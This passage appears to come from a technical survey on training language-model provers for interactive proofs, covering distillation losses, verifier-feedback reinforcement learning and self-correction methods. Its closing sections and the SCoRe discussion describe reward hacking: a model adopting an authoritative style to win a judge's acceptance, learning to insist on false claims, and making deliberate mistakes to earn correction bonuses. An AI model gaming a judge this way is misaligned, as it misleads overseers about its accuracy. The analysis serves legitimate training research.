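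An expert may also need information that the verifier doesn't see. In the Hamilton-cycle protocol, the prover relabels a graph and may later have to reveal the relabelling. An expert who takes over between those steps must either see the student's private notes or work out the relabelling from the two graphs. In sum-check, the expert could also label a check and a correction in the student's notes before the student sends the message to the verifier.

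### What the labels cost

Labelling every turn of 10,000 exchanges with 20 turns each takes 200,000 labels, or more than 6,600 hours of human work at two minutes per label. A program can label the turns much more cheaply if the honest prover is efficient. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) builds on doubly-efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in close to linear time. For proofs without an efficient honest prover, exact labels may be practical only on small problems, where the model may not make the mistakes it makes on large ones.

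A stronger language model can serve as the expert and supply labels where no honest prover exists, but its labels may be wrong. Like the reasoning models that lost accuracy after reading a failed draft, it may accept a false statement from the student and build on it. Telling the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns and that they may contain errors might reduce this risk, although a similar warning did little for those reasoning models. A sound verifier can check the completed exchange and discard most bad corrections. Without one, a developer would need another way to tell whether the expert corrected the student's mistake or adopted it.

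## Can a stronger model supervise every token the learner writes?

An expert who corrects a model's turns has to write a reply for each one. When the expert is a language model, on-policy distillation takes less computation and gives feedback on every token. The student, the model in training, writes a complete reply. The teacher, usually a stronger model, then computes, at every position in the reply, the probability it would have given each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, and five student replies of 200 tokens each yield 1,000 sets of probabilities. In the earlier software study that mixed teacher and student turns, this method did slightly better than cloning.

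The method assumes that the teacher's probabilities still provide useful guidance after the student has made a mistake. Most tests of this assumption use competition mathematics, where the student writes one long solution and no verifier asks questions.

### Two ways to measure disagreement

Let T(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some position, and S(v) the student's probability for the same token. The loss at that position is usually one of these:

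forward KL = the sum over all tokens v of T(v) · log(T(v) / S(v))

reverse KL = the sum over all tokens v of S(v) · log(S(v) / T(v))

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher.

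Suppose the student has just split nine into five and four, and the rules still let it withdraw. To keep the example small, let there be only two possible next tokens: "Wait", which begins a withdrawal, and "Next", which carries on. The teacher gives "Wait" probability q and the student gives it p. Training changes the student's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and a small step moves them in proportion to

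q − p under forward KL, and

p(1 − p) · (log-odds of q − log-odds of p) under reverse KL.

The table shows the result when the teacher's probability q is 0.8.

| Student's probability of "Wait" | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 3.19 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.059 |
| 0.001 | 5.03 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

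If a student almost never writes "Wait", forward KL pushes it strongly towards the word, while reverse KL hardly does. This matters for a prover trained only on accepted transcripts, because they contain no withdrawals.

Reverse KL penalizes a student with a narrow repertoire less than forward KL does. If the teacher divides its probability equally between two good openings, a student that always uses the same one has a reverse KL of only log 2, or 0.69, but an infinite forward KL. At the opening token, however, both losses are still lowest when the student chooses each opening half the time, even if, like the earlier model, it can carry out a direct calculation but not a proof by contradiction. The model's trouble with the proof appears only in later tokens, and Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* that standard implementations adjust each token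 only for the disagreement at its own position. If later disagreement counted too, and the proof by contradiction added 5 to the total loss, the loss would be lowest when the student opened with the calculation 99.3% of the time.

In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried adding disagreement on later tokens to each token's loss, but this never improved on the standard method. They suspect that noise from hundreds of later tokens hides the effect of any one choice.

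### Why a first word is not a correction

An expert's corrected turn might read "Wait, the five should be six and the four should be three." A student that trains on this sentence learns to predict each word from the correct words before it. In on-policy distillation, the preceding words are the student's own, such as "Next, I split five into three and two." The teacher may favour "Wait" over "Next" as the first word. The text still continues from "Next", so the teacher may favour "Wait" again at every later position in the sentence. Jiang and colleagues call this signal fragmented because it repeats the first word of the correction without ever showing the second.

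They accept that the signal has some value, since a student that learns to write "Wait" may be able to finish the correction itself. Fresh rollouts also help, because once some of the student's replies contain "Wait", the teacher can supervise the words after it. But under reverse KL, a student that initially writes "Wait" only one time in 1,000 may take a long time to produce such replies.

### Can the teacher finish what the student started?

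If a teacher can't reach the right answer from the student's unfinished attempt, there is little reason to trust its token probabilities there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Meet Students Where They Are*, using five sets of competition problems. They cut off the student's attempts at different points and had the teacher continue. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-4B, a model of the same size with more training.

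| Share of the student's attempt given to the teacher | Original teacher | Retrained teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% |

The student alone solved 12.5% of the problems, so the original teacher's lead shrank from 48.5 percentage points to 9.9. Some loss is inevitable when only the last tenth of an attempt is left to write, but the teacher lost almost half its accuracy after reading just the first quarter, when it still had plenty of room to start again. In a second pair, the accuracy of a larger teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell less, from 46.6% to 36.5%.

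These prefixes include correct work as well as mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues didn't give the teacher unfinished attempts of its own for comparison. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) helps separate the effect of length from that of error by sorting the student's attempts by final answer. As the prefix grew, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly on attempts that ended wrong but held steady or rose on those that ended right, so length alone can't explain the fall.

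In May 2026, Liu and colleagues found a similar decline with a much larger size gap between the models. Their student had 1.5 billion parameters and their teacher 32 billion, both from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. A curve fitted to the teacher's accuracy on AIME problems starts near 70% for the shortest prefixes and levels off near 41% for long ones, with the midpoint of the fall at about 7,400 tokens. After on-policy distillation of the student, the curve leveled off at 23%, with the midpoint at about 7,000 tokens.

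They conclude that distillation led the student to write text that was even harder for the teacher to continue. Selection could also contribute, since a better student may finish the easier problems sooner, so more of the long prefixes would come from failing attempts.

Liu and colleagues also found that the teacher became less confident on longer prefixes. They argue that its probabilities then stop distinguishing good tokens from bad ones, and that training reinforces whatever the student already prefers. The claim about the teacher's probabilities is sound, but the claim about reinforcement doesn't follow from the two-token formula. If the teacher gives each of the two tokens a probability of 1/2, reverse KL pushes the student towards 1/2, which makes the student less certain.

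The proposed remedy adds a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident at the next position. Across six benchmarks in mathematics and code, it raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average accuracy to 48.4%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary on-policy distillation. But rewarding confidence is risky. With ten times the usual weight on this reward, the student tended to write repetitive text that made the teacher confident without solving the problem. A teacher could also be very confident in a step that follows from an earlier error, such as splitting five into three and two when the five is wrong.

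Zhang and colleagues instead retrained the teacher. They gave it the student's unfinished attempts and used reinforcement learning to reward continuations that reached the right answer. As the table shows, the retrained teacher recovered far more often, although it became worse at solving problems from the start. Its student still did best, reaching 35.3%, compared with 31.5% under the original teacher and 32.0% under a teacher given the same amount of extra training on whole problems. In two other pairs of models, retraining the teacher raised the student's accuracy by 3.0 and 0.8 points over ordinary distillation, though the smaller gain could be noise.

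### Do students correct their errors or continue from them?

In *Correcting or Continuing?* (October 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked what happens when nearly all the training problems are hard for the student. From 8,000 candidates, they kept problems that the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved at most 75% of the time, and trained it on 904 of them with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. They tried forward and reverse KL, and trained either the whole student or a small added component.

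Accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME fell by 6.7 to 13.3 points in all five main configurations. The KL divergence also kept falling during training, so the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's while it solved fewer problems. Yang and colleagues infer that the teacher's probabilities, conditioned on a wrong start, trained the student to continue from its errors.

The evidence suggests a decline, but it is weak. Repeating one configuration with three random seeds gave changes of −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. On the 2025 AIME, two of the trained students each solved one more problem than before. The paper's strongest statistic is eight declines out of eight, but those eight include one run without a teacher and another that imitated reference solutions.

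The explanation is also uncertain. Training with the same code raised a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 grade-school problems. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to correct prefixes, but this model got more than half the problems wrong before training. Its wrong attempts may have contained long correct stretches, but nobody measured this.

The choice of student may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that distilling into Qwen3-1.7B was unstable, with early gains followed by a gradual decline, and they blame the model's extensive earlier training. But when Jiang and colleagues trained the same model on a broad set of about 40,000 problems, ordinary on-policy distillation raised its average by 0.9 points. That fits the view that concentrating on hard problems does harm, although the teacher and other settings also differed.

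### Which teacher errors does the student copy?

A teacher can also introduce mistakes that the student would rarely make on its own. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to stop after the seventh item in a list of eight scored items about 20% of the time. The students almost never did this. The experiment covered four model families, with students of 0.8 to 7 billion parameters.

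After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' rate of this error by 13 to 23 points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points. This matches the two-token table, where the reverse-KL gradient shrinks with the student's own probability. To test that explanation, the researchers enlarged the reverse-KL gradient at the stopping decision to match forward KL's and changed nothing else. The students then acquired the error in both model pairs tested.

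Reverse KL delays such errors but doesn't reliably block them. When training ran five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students picked up the error. A Qwen3 student that already made the error in 1.3% of its outputs reached the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps, and even a starting rate of 0.11% was enough for a large rise. The error can also spread through a related decision. Students that often ran past the end of the list learned to stop sooner, and some then began to stop too early.

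A withdrawal is rare in the same way as this error, so reverse KL may be just as slow to teach it. Li and colleagues didn't test rare helpful behaviour. If such behaviour follows the same rule, a few written examples of withdrawal could help a lot by raising the student's starting probability of withdrawing from almost nothing to 1%. A developer could also use forward KL, but the student would then copy more of the teacher's faults.

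### When is the student's own text worth the cost?

Off-policy distillation uses the same losses on text that the teacher wrote. It takes less compute because the developer can generate the text once and reuse it. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, September 2026) compared on-policy and off-policy distillation while varying the KL direction and the learning rate separately. Its main experiments distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into one with 1 billion, on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target.

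The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The choice of loss mattered more. Forward KL gave 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The formulas suggest a reason. Under forward KL, the push on each token is T(v) − S(v), which lies between −1 and 1, so a modest change in the text has only a modest effect on the total push. Reverse KL contains the logarithm of S(v)/T(v), which can grow without limit when a token is likely under the student but nearly impossible under the teacher.

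The student's own text did help on a harder version of Countdown with four numbers instead of three, where accuracy was 10–15% higher than with the teacher's text under both losses. It may also help with longer answers. Replies in the main experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little room to compound. In a follow-up with solutions averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL scored highest at the lower learning rate, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once. A prover's exchange is more like these longer solutions than the short replies.

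Di and colleagues compared what a student would eventually learn from several teachers under each loss. Forward KL leads to the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities. Reverse KL leads to a geometric average, which raises each teacher's probability to the power of that teacher's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose two equally weighted teachers give the right one of two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.0001. The ordinary average is about 0.50 and the geometric average about 0.09, so under reverse KL one badly mistaken teacher can make the student unlikely to choose the right answer. When the other teachers are uninformed rather than mistaken, the geometric average can preserve more of a confident expert's preference than the ordinary average does.

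Over whole replies, the geometric average can also favour a bad opening. In one example, an expert with 90% of the weight gives the right first token a probability of 0.99, and a second teacher picks tokens at random. After the right token, the expert strongly favours one continuation, but after the wrong one it gives all continuations equal probability. The many continuations of the wrong token add up, so the wrong opening gains weight as replies get longer. The combined student chooses the right opening 85% of the time with 40 tokens, but only 11% with 100. Under forward KL, it does so 94% of the time at any length.

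This result applies to training that takes the whole reply into account. Standard token-by-token training ignores the continuations when it adjusts the opening, and in this example a learner trained that way would choose correctly 98% of the time.

### Showing the teacher the solution

A teacher that has seen a correct solution should be harder to mislead. In self-distillation, a copy of the student acts as the teacher and reads the reference solution as well as the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared self-distillation with using a separate 8-billion-parameter teacher that didn't see the solution. They also tested their own method, in which the teacher rewrites the student's whole attempt and the student trains on the rewrite. The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

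| Training | 4B student, separate teacher without the solution | 4B student, self-teacher with the solution | 8B student, self-teacher with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 41.4% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 34.3% | 34.3% | 43.6% |
| Teacher scores the student's attempt | 35.8% | 36.3% | 47.2% |
| Teacher rewrites the attempt first | 37.9% | 37.7% | 50.1% |

For the smaller student, a self-teacher with the solution did about as well as a larger teacher without it, so the solution may have made up for the difference in size. Rewriting the attempt added another 1.4 to 2.9 points whether or not the teacher had the solution, so which text the teacher supervises apparently matters as well as what information the teacher has.

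Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Kaur and colleagues that self-distillation with access to the solution can also make thinking models worse, because it disturbs the signal at the points where they choose between approaches or correct themselves. None of these experiments isolates the effect of only warning the teacher that the earlier text contains an error. When models solved problems after reading a failed draft, such a warning didn't remove the loss in performance on most tasks.

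### What should the teacher supervise after a false turn?

Rewriting suits mistakes that are still in the student's private notes. But it removes the mistake from the text, so it can't teach the student to withdraw a false message that the verifier has already received. Teaching that requires keeping the false message in the context and putting the teacher's correction after it.

In strict sum-check, the student cannot correct a false message, so the loss should leave out everything after the first one, just as an expert should stop labelling there. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* similarly trains on failed mathematics attempts only up to an estimated cutoff. A prover's developer often doesn't need to estimate, because an honest prover program can identify the first false message exactly.

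Where withdrawals are possible, a developer can first test the teacher with the planted-split test suggested earlier for the prover. A teacher that usually continues from the false split would train the student in detail to defend it.

Giving the teacher the true counts would help it pass this test, but the student has to work without them. Suppose 5% of the student's splits are false and the student can't tell which. The teacher can, and writes "Wait" with probability 0.8 after a false split and 0.001 after a true one. The student can learn only one probability for both cases, so Di and colleagues' two averages apply. Forward KL would teach it to write "Wait" after 4.1% of all splits, and reverse KL after 0.15%. Neither would make the student better at finding its mistakes. The teacher's knowledge becomes useful only if the student can check a split for itself, for instance by recounting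 a small formula in its notes.

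## What does reinforcement learning from the verdict add?

A teacher's token probabilities can mislead a student once the student's text contains a mistake, but a sound verifier's verdict remains just as reliable. Amit and colleagues use that verdict in Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), where the model interacts with the verifier and learns from the exchanges the verifier accepts. The model needs no demonstrator, and it trains in contexts its own turns create, including ones that contain mistakes. However, it gets only one accept-or-reject verdict per exchange, regardless of the number of turns.

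Amit and colleagues tested RLVF with a sound verifier, but their protocol had only one round. The other experiments in this section concern mathematics, puzzles, summaries and dialogue, where an answer key or a trained model replaces the verifier.

### From the verdict to an update

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a question and let the model answer it.
2. Run the verifier's code to get a query, let the model reply, and continue until the exchange is complete.
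3. If the verifier rejects, leave the parameters θ as they are and draw another question.
4. If the verifier accepts, add up the gradients of the log-probabilities α<sub>s</sub> of all the tokens the model wrote, multiply by the learning rate λ, and add the result to θ:

θ ← θ + λ · (∇log α<sub>1</sub> + ∇log α<sub>2</sub> + … + ∇log α<sub>n</sub>)

This is the transcript-learning update without the product of token probabilities in front. The derivation shows why the product is no longer needed. For one question, let P(o) be the probability that the model and the verifier together produce the exchange o. The model's verifiability on that question is the sum of P(o) over all the exchanges that the verifier accepts. P(o) is a product of the model's token probabilities and the verifier's query probabilities, and only the model's depend on θ. The identity ∇P = P · ∇log P then gives

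∇verifiability = the sum over accepted exchanges o of P(o) · (∇log α<sub>1</sub> + … + ∇log α<sub>n</sub>).

A sum weighted by P(o) is an average over exchanges that the model generates. So if the learner generates one exchange and updates only when the verifier accepts, it follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of verifiability. In transcript learning, the learner must multiply by the model's probability of producing the exchange, because the demonstrator chooses it. RLVF doesn't need this factor because the model already produces each exchange with that probability.

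RLVF raises verifiability directly, whereas transcript learning raises only a lower bound on it. RLVF gives the same credit to any valid pair of Bézout coefficients, whether or not a demonstrator would have chosen it. If the rules allow withdrawals, a model that splits nine into five and four, withdraws the split and then finishes correctly also gets full credit.

The update also reinforces wrong answers that the verifier happens to accept. With only two shuffled graphs as challenges, a quarter of bluffs succeed, and a model that can rarely prove anything would learn mostly from the bluffs that succeed. A developer should therefore train with enough challenges to make lucky acceptances rare compared with honest ones.

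### A month of training for a one-round proof

Amit and colleagues applied RLVF to their greatest-common-divisor prover, starting from a model trained on transcripts without annotations. In their results table, verifiability rises from 60.3% to 78.3%, while correctness barely changes (98.8% and 98.9%). In the main text, however, the rise is from 40% to 79.3%, and in the caption of the training curve the starting value is 48%. These figures conflict, since the paper mentions only one RLVF run. The final values agree closely, but the gain could be anywhere from 18 to 39 percentage points.

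The improvement took about four million iterations. If each iteration used the batch of 2,048 questions described in the caption, the model generated about eight billion proofs, whereas transcript learning used about 100 million examples. The run lasted a month and four days on a machine with one graphics processor. The runs with annotated transcripts took about 75 minutes each, and the best result with annotations was 96.0%. So in this task, where an honest prover can write out its intermediate steps, imitation was more effective and needed far less training. RLVF can also train a model that writes annotations, but the paper reports no run that combined RLVF with annotations.

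RLVF's update is a form of policy gradient, a standard family of reinforcement-learning methods. Amit and colleagues leave the conditions under which it converges to future work. The gradient is unbiased, but this doesn't establish how many exchanges the learner needs.

Developers now widely use closely related methods, such as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with an answer key. An answer key works only for training questions with known answers, while a sound verifier can also check answers once the model is in use.

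### Why the model has to succeed sometimes

Reinforcement learning from the verdict never updates a model whose exchanges are never accepted. Suppose a prover gives an acceptable message 70% of the time, independently at each turn, and the verifier requires ten in a row. The verifier then accepts 0.7<sup>10</sup> of exchanges, or 2.8%. In batches of 16 exchanges, about 63% of batches contain no accepted exchange and so don't update the model.

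Amit and colleagues therefore suggest training a model with transcript learning until it succeeds reasonably often, then improving it with RLVF. Their own run followed this order, which is also common in dialogue research. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), for example, begins with supervised training on 1,580 annotated conversations in which an agent uses tools.

A developer can also begin with short exchanges, such as sum-checks over two or three variables, and add variables as the model improves. Another option is to give more weight to questions the model rarely gets right. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights that common methods give to a question the model answers correctly with probability p. The plainest methods give every question a weight of 1, GRPO uses 1/√(p(1 − p)), and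 a newer method called MaxRL uses 1/p. At p = 2.8%, these weights are 1, 6 and 35. The larger weights make better use of a rare success, but they don't help when a batch contains no successes.

### One bit for the whole exchange

Most current methods compare each exchange with others on the same question. If the verifier accepts one of 16 exchanges, the average reward is 1/16. Subtracting this baseline from each reward gives every token in the accepted exchange a weight of 15/16 and every token in the others a weight of −1/16. The baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their direction on average.

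The verdict doesn't show which turn was at fault. In the ten-turn example, the first message is right in 70% of all exchanges and in 69% of rejected ones, so a rejection is almost no evidence that the first message was wrong. If the model fails at turn seven, the update also makes the six correct messages before it less likely. Over many exchanges these errors cancel, because correct messages appear more often in accepted exchanges, but the model has to generate all those exchanges first. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment.

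Several recent methods add a signal for each turn:

- Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, train a model to alternate between solving a problem and checking its solution. Each solution earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each check earns 1 or −1 depending on whether its verdict was correct. The baseline for a step is the average reward of steps with the same record so far, such as one failed solution followed by a correct check.
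- *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* introduces FACA, which supplements the final result with a signal from the simulated user's immediate reactions.
- *TRACER* (2026) trains models to imitate human users. It aligns each generated conversation with a real one, bases the overall reward on the total mismatch, and uses local mismatches to adjust the weight of individual turns.

Some of these signals suit a prover better than others. A human judge may react to a false statement, but the next query in sum-check is a random number whether the prover's last message was true or false. Comparing proofs with a reference transcript would penalise valid proofs that differ from the transcript.

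An honest prover program can do better, because it can find the first false message exactly. In the ten-turn example, an average exchange contains 2.3 correct messages before the first error, so the model would learn something from almost every exchange. But a developer with such a program could also use its replies as labels, as in DAgger. Per-turn rewards are therefore most useful when a program can check a message but can't write one.

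### Does the reward teach repair?

Suppose the rules allow withdrawals. The model makes a false split in a share f of exchanges, and after a false split it withdraws with probability r. If nothing else can go wrong, its verifiability is 1 − f + f·r. A small training step then changes the log-odds of the two behaviours in proportion to

f(1 − f)(1 − r), away from the false split, and

f · r(1 − r), towards the withdrawal.

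With f = 5% and r = 0.1%, these come to 0.047 and 0.00005. Training therefore pushes about 950 times as hard against making the mistake as towards repairing it. As mistakes become rarer, the model also gets less practice at repair. If written examples first raise r to 10%, the ratio falls to about ten. This is another reason to include some withdrawals in the transcripts, even if reinforcement learning follows.

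Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem in 2024 when they used reinforcement learning to teach Gemini models to revise their answers. Rewarding the second attempt made both attempts more accurate, but the difference between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model that gets the first attempt right and repeats it can earn the same reward as one that learns to correct a wrong attempt.

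The SCoRe method has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first attempt, so that it keeps making its usual mistakes and has something to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α · (second reward − first reward), where α is a constant, ideally above 1. This raises the total reward when the model corrects a wrong answer and lowers it by the same amount when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

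On 500 mathematics problems, the trained model got 60.0% right at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. It corrected 29 of its 200 wrong answers and changed seven right ones to wrong. Before training, it had corrected 23 wrong answers and changed 79 right ones to wrong, so most of the improvement came from better first attempts and fewer harmful changes. The model also corrected a larger share of its wrong first attempts, 14.5% compared with just under 10% before training. Leaving out the first stage cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6. Two points is only about ten problems, so these comparisons are not very precise. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision.

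The bonus would be risky for a prover, which could earn more by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it. With α above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α in total, while two right answers earn 2. Kumar and colleagues' model showed no sign of making deliberate mistakes, since its first attempts became more accurate. A reward based only on the verdict gives no incentive to make them, because an exchange with a corrected mistake earns the same as one with no mistakes.

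Ma and colleagues first gave each model supervised training on 3,000 to 5,000 examples. Each example contained up to four attempts, each followed by a check, and the wrong attempts came from the model's own answers. They then compared rewarding each step with giving a single reward for the final answer. The table shows accuracy on the same kind of test, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | After supervised stage | Then rewards for each step | Or reward for final answer |
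|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 49.6% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% |

Reinforcement learning added between 1.8 and 5.4 points. The 30-point jump for Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from the supervised stage. It probably had little to do with repair, since training on the same number of long solutions from another model gave 80.2%. Both kinds of reward made models better at correcting wrong answers and less likely to change right ones to wrong ones. Rewarding each step improved the accuracy of the checks more, but didn't consistently improve final answers. Solutions had few steps, so credit assignment may not have been much of an obstacle.

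Ma and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B caught 57% of wrong first answers when it checked them by solving the problem again. When it examined the answers without doing so, it caught 68% but also rejected more right answers. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model that recalculates a step can easily repeat its mistake.

### Stored conversations or live ones?

Reinforcement learning can also use stored conversations, with the model writing only the next turn and being rewarded for that turn. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared this static method with training on whole conversations between the model and a simulated user. Both methods use rewards, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the contexts the model trains on.

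Gemma-3-4B was trained on conversations about mathematics problems and on document editing. A 7-billion-parameter model simulated the user, either with instructions alone or with further training on conversations. BLEU measures how closely the edited text matches a reference.

| Training | Mathematics, accuracy | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Stored conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
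| Live, simulator with instructions only | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Live, simulator with further training | 91.5% | 34.6 |

In mathematics, training on live conversations gave accuracy 4.3 points higher than training on stored ones. The standard deviation across the three runs was 3.4 points, so this is only moderate evidence that the contexts matter. In editing, live training with the simpler simulator did worse than no training at all. Wang and colleagues blame simulators that accept poor work or give away the answer. Their better simulator learned from conversations generated by a much larger model, not from real people, so the experiment doesn't show how well this approach would prepare a model for human users.

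Wang and colleagues' theory separates two sources of error. The first is the familiar mismatch between the stored contexts and the model's own, and the resulting loss in performance can grow quadratically with the number of turns. The second is the difference between the simulated user and a real one, for which they prove a bound of the same form. The quadratic growth assumes a reward at every turn, but in the experiments the model received a single reward at the end.

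For a prover, the second source of error disappears if the verifier is a program. The developer can then train the model against the same program it will face in use, so only the questions can differ.

### Where can the advantage come from?

Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores for reinforcement learning. They could instead train the language model on the choices directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why the two-stage method works better. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the same choices, yet the language model's own samples add none. By the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source.

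The two routes provably lead to the same model under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the language model. In an experiment on summarising text, however, the reinforcement-learning route produced better results, although both routes used the same starting model, preference data and training algorithm. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and training favoured the best over the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, this version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, regardless of how much of the preference data was used.

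Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of texts made almost no difference, though it should have helped if the extra samples simply made optimisation easier. They also doubt that learning to recover from mistakes is the reason, because a language model can't delete what it has written.

They favour the explanation that checking is often easier to learn than doing. In a maze, a few examples can teach a model that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but learning to walk the maze directly requires examples of the right direction at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among behaviours that do well under some simple rule.

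They tested this explanation by removing the gap between checking and doing. When summaries were only two words long, reinforcement learning improved the win rate by about one point at most. When the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, it didn't improve the results. A checker for that reward would need the reference summaries, and a model that had them could just copy them. The first test is ambiguous because a two-word summary also leaves little room for errors to compound. The second test avoids this problem, so it is better evidence for the explanation.

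Interactive proofs have this gap by design, since the verifier must do less work than an honest prover. Swamy and colleagues say similar arguments apply to reinforcement learning with a verifier, but they didn't test this.

The puzzle about information is also easier to resolve here, because the transcripts contain only some of the accepted exchanges, while the verifier's code determines the verdict on every possible exchange. A verdict on an exchange that isn't in the transcripts can therefore give the learner new information. Each verdict provides at most one bit, and about 0.19 bits on average when the verifier accepts 2.8% of exchanges.

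Reinforcement learning can also help when the model can't match the demonstrator. For example, the earlier model could carry out a direct calculation but not a proof by contradiction, yet it learned from next-token prediction to attempt both. Under RLVF, only exchanges that open with a calculation lead to an update, so the model moves towards always choosing the calculation.

### Can ordinary training recover the result?

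In November 2026, Sheng and colleagues showed that a model can reach the result of reinforcement learning without being trained on its loss. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with MaxRL for 1,000 steps and saved the 4,096 responses it wrote at each step. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these responses in their original order, using ordinary next-token prediction with one update per batch. The copy received no rewards, and the data included wrong answers as well as right ones.

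On four benchmarks, the copy's accuracy differed from the original run's by an average of only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points during training. One benchmark was Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles where the original model started at 2% and ended near 70%.

Reusing the reinforcement-learning loss on the same responses raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark at first, but accuracy then fell almost to zero by step 100. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, whose average effect is zero when a model trains on its own responses. Once the copy differs slightly from the model that wrote the responses, the baseline pushes it further away with each update. Next-token prediction instead pulls the copy back towards that model. Amit and colleagues' update has no baseline, so replaying it would mean imitating the accepted exchanges.

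The order of the data also mattered. When the copy was trained on the batches in reverse, its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, because it was learning from the best version of the model. It then fell back to 57% as the responses came from earlier, weaker versions. A random order gave a result in between.

Often the copy didn't need the earlier batches. Training it repeatedly on only the last batch, 0.1% of the responses, brought it within one percentage point of the original on three benchmarks. But a smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come that close on grade-school problems. In a maze task, training on the last batch gave 15.7% accuracy and training on the last ten gave 24.7%, compared with 25.2% for the original.

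These results suggest that imitation is limited more by its data than by its loss. Given the right text, next-token prediction could teach the model nearly everything that reinforcement learning had. The hard part was finding responses that succeed more often and that the model can write. The copy was trained without rewards, but rewards had already made successful kinds of response more common in the archive it learned from. This agrees with the earlier finding that cloning matches an expert produced by reinforcement learning from the same base model, but falls short of a much stronger, unrelated one.

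Someone still has to run the reinforcement learning first, and the copy learns the final model's remaining errors along with its successes. The experiments also used small models that mostly wrote a single response to each problem, so they don't show whether the method preserves the ability to repair mistakes over several turns. If it does, transcripts from a prover trained with RLVF could have an advantage over transcripts from an honest prover, because they would contain the model's own mistakes followed by whatever repairs it had learned to make.

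## What changes when the judge is a person or a trained model?

Reinforcement learning makes accepted exchanges more common. If a sound verifier decides what to accept, nearly all of those exchanges contain right answers. A judge doesn't guarantee this, because it may be right about most of what a model writes at the start of training and still accept one kind of wrong answer almost every time.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 62%. If the model becomes ten percentage points more accurate, acceptance rises by seven points. But suppose the judge also accepts 95% of answers written in an authoritative style, whether they are right or wrong. If the original model adopts that style, acceptance rises by 33 points, and greater accuracy no longer increases it. The change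 in style is another covariate shift, this time in the judge's inputs, and testing the judge on the model's original answers wouldn't have revealed the weakness because none of them used that style.

A judge can also change what a model learns to do after a mistake. In the counting procedure with withdrawals, a model that defends a false split always loses eventually, so reinforcement learning can only favour withdrawing it. If a judge more often accepts models that insist than models that withdraw, the same training teaches the model to insist.

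### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

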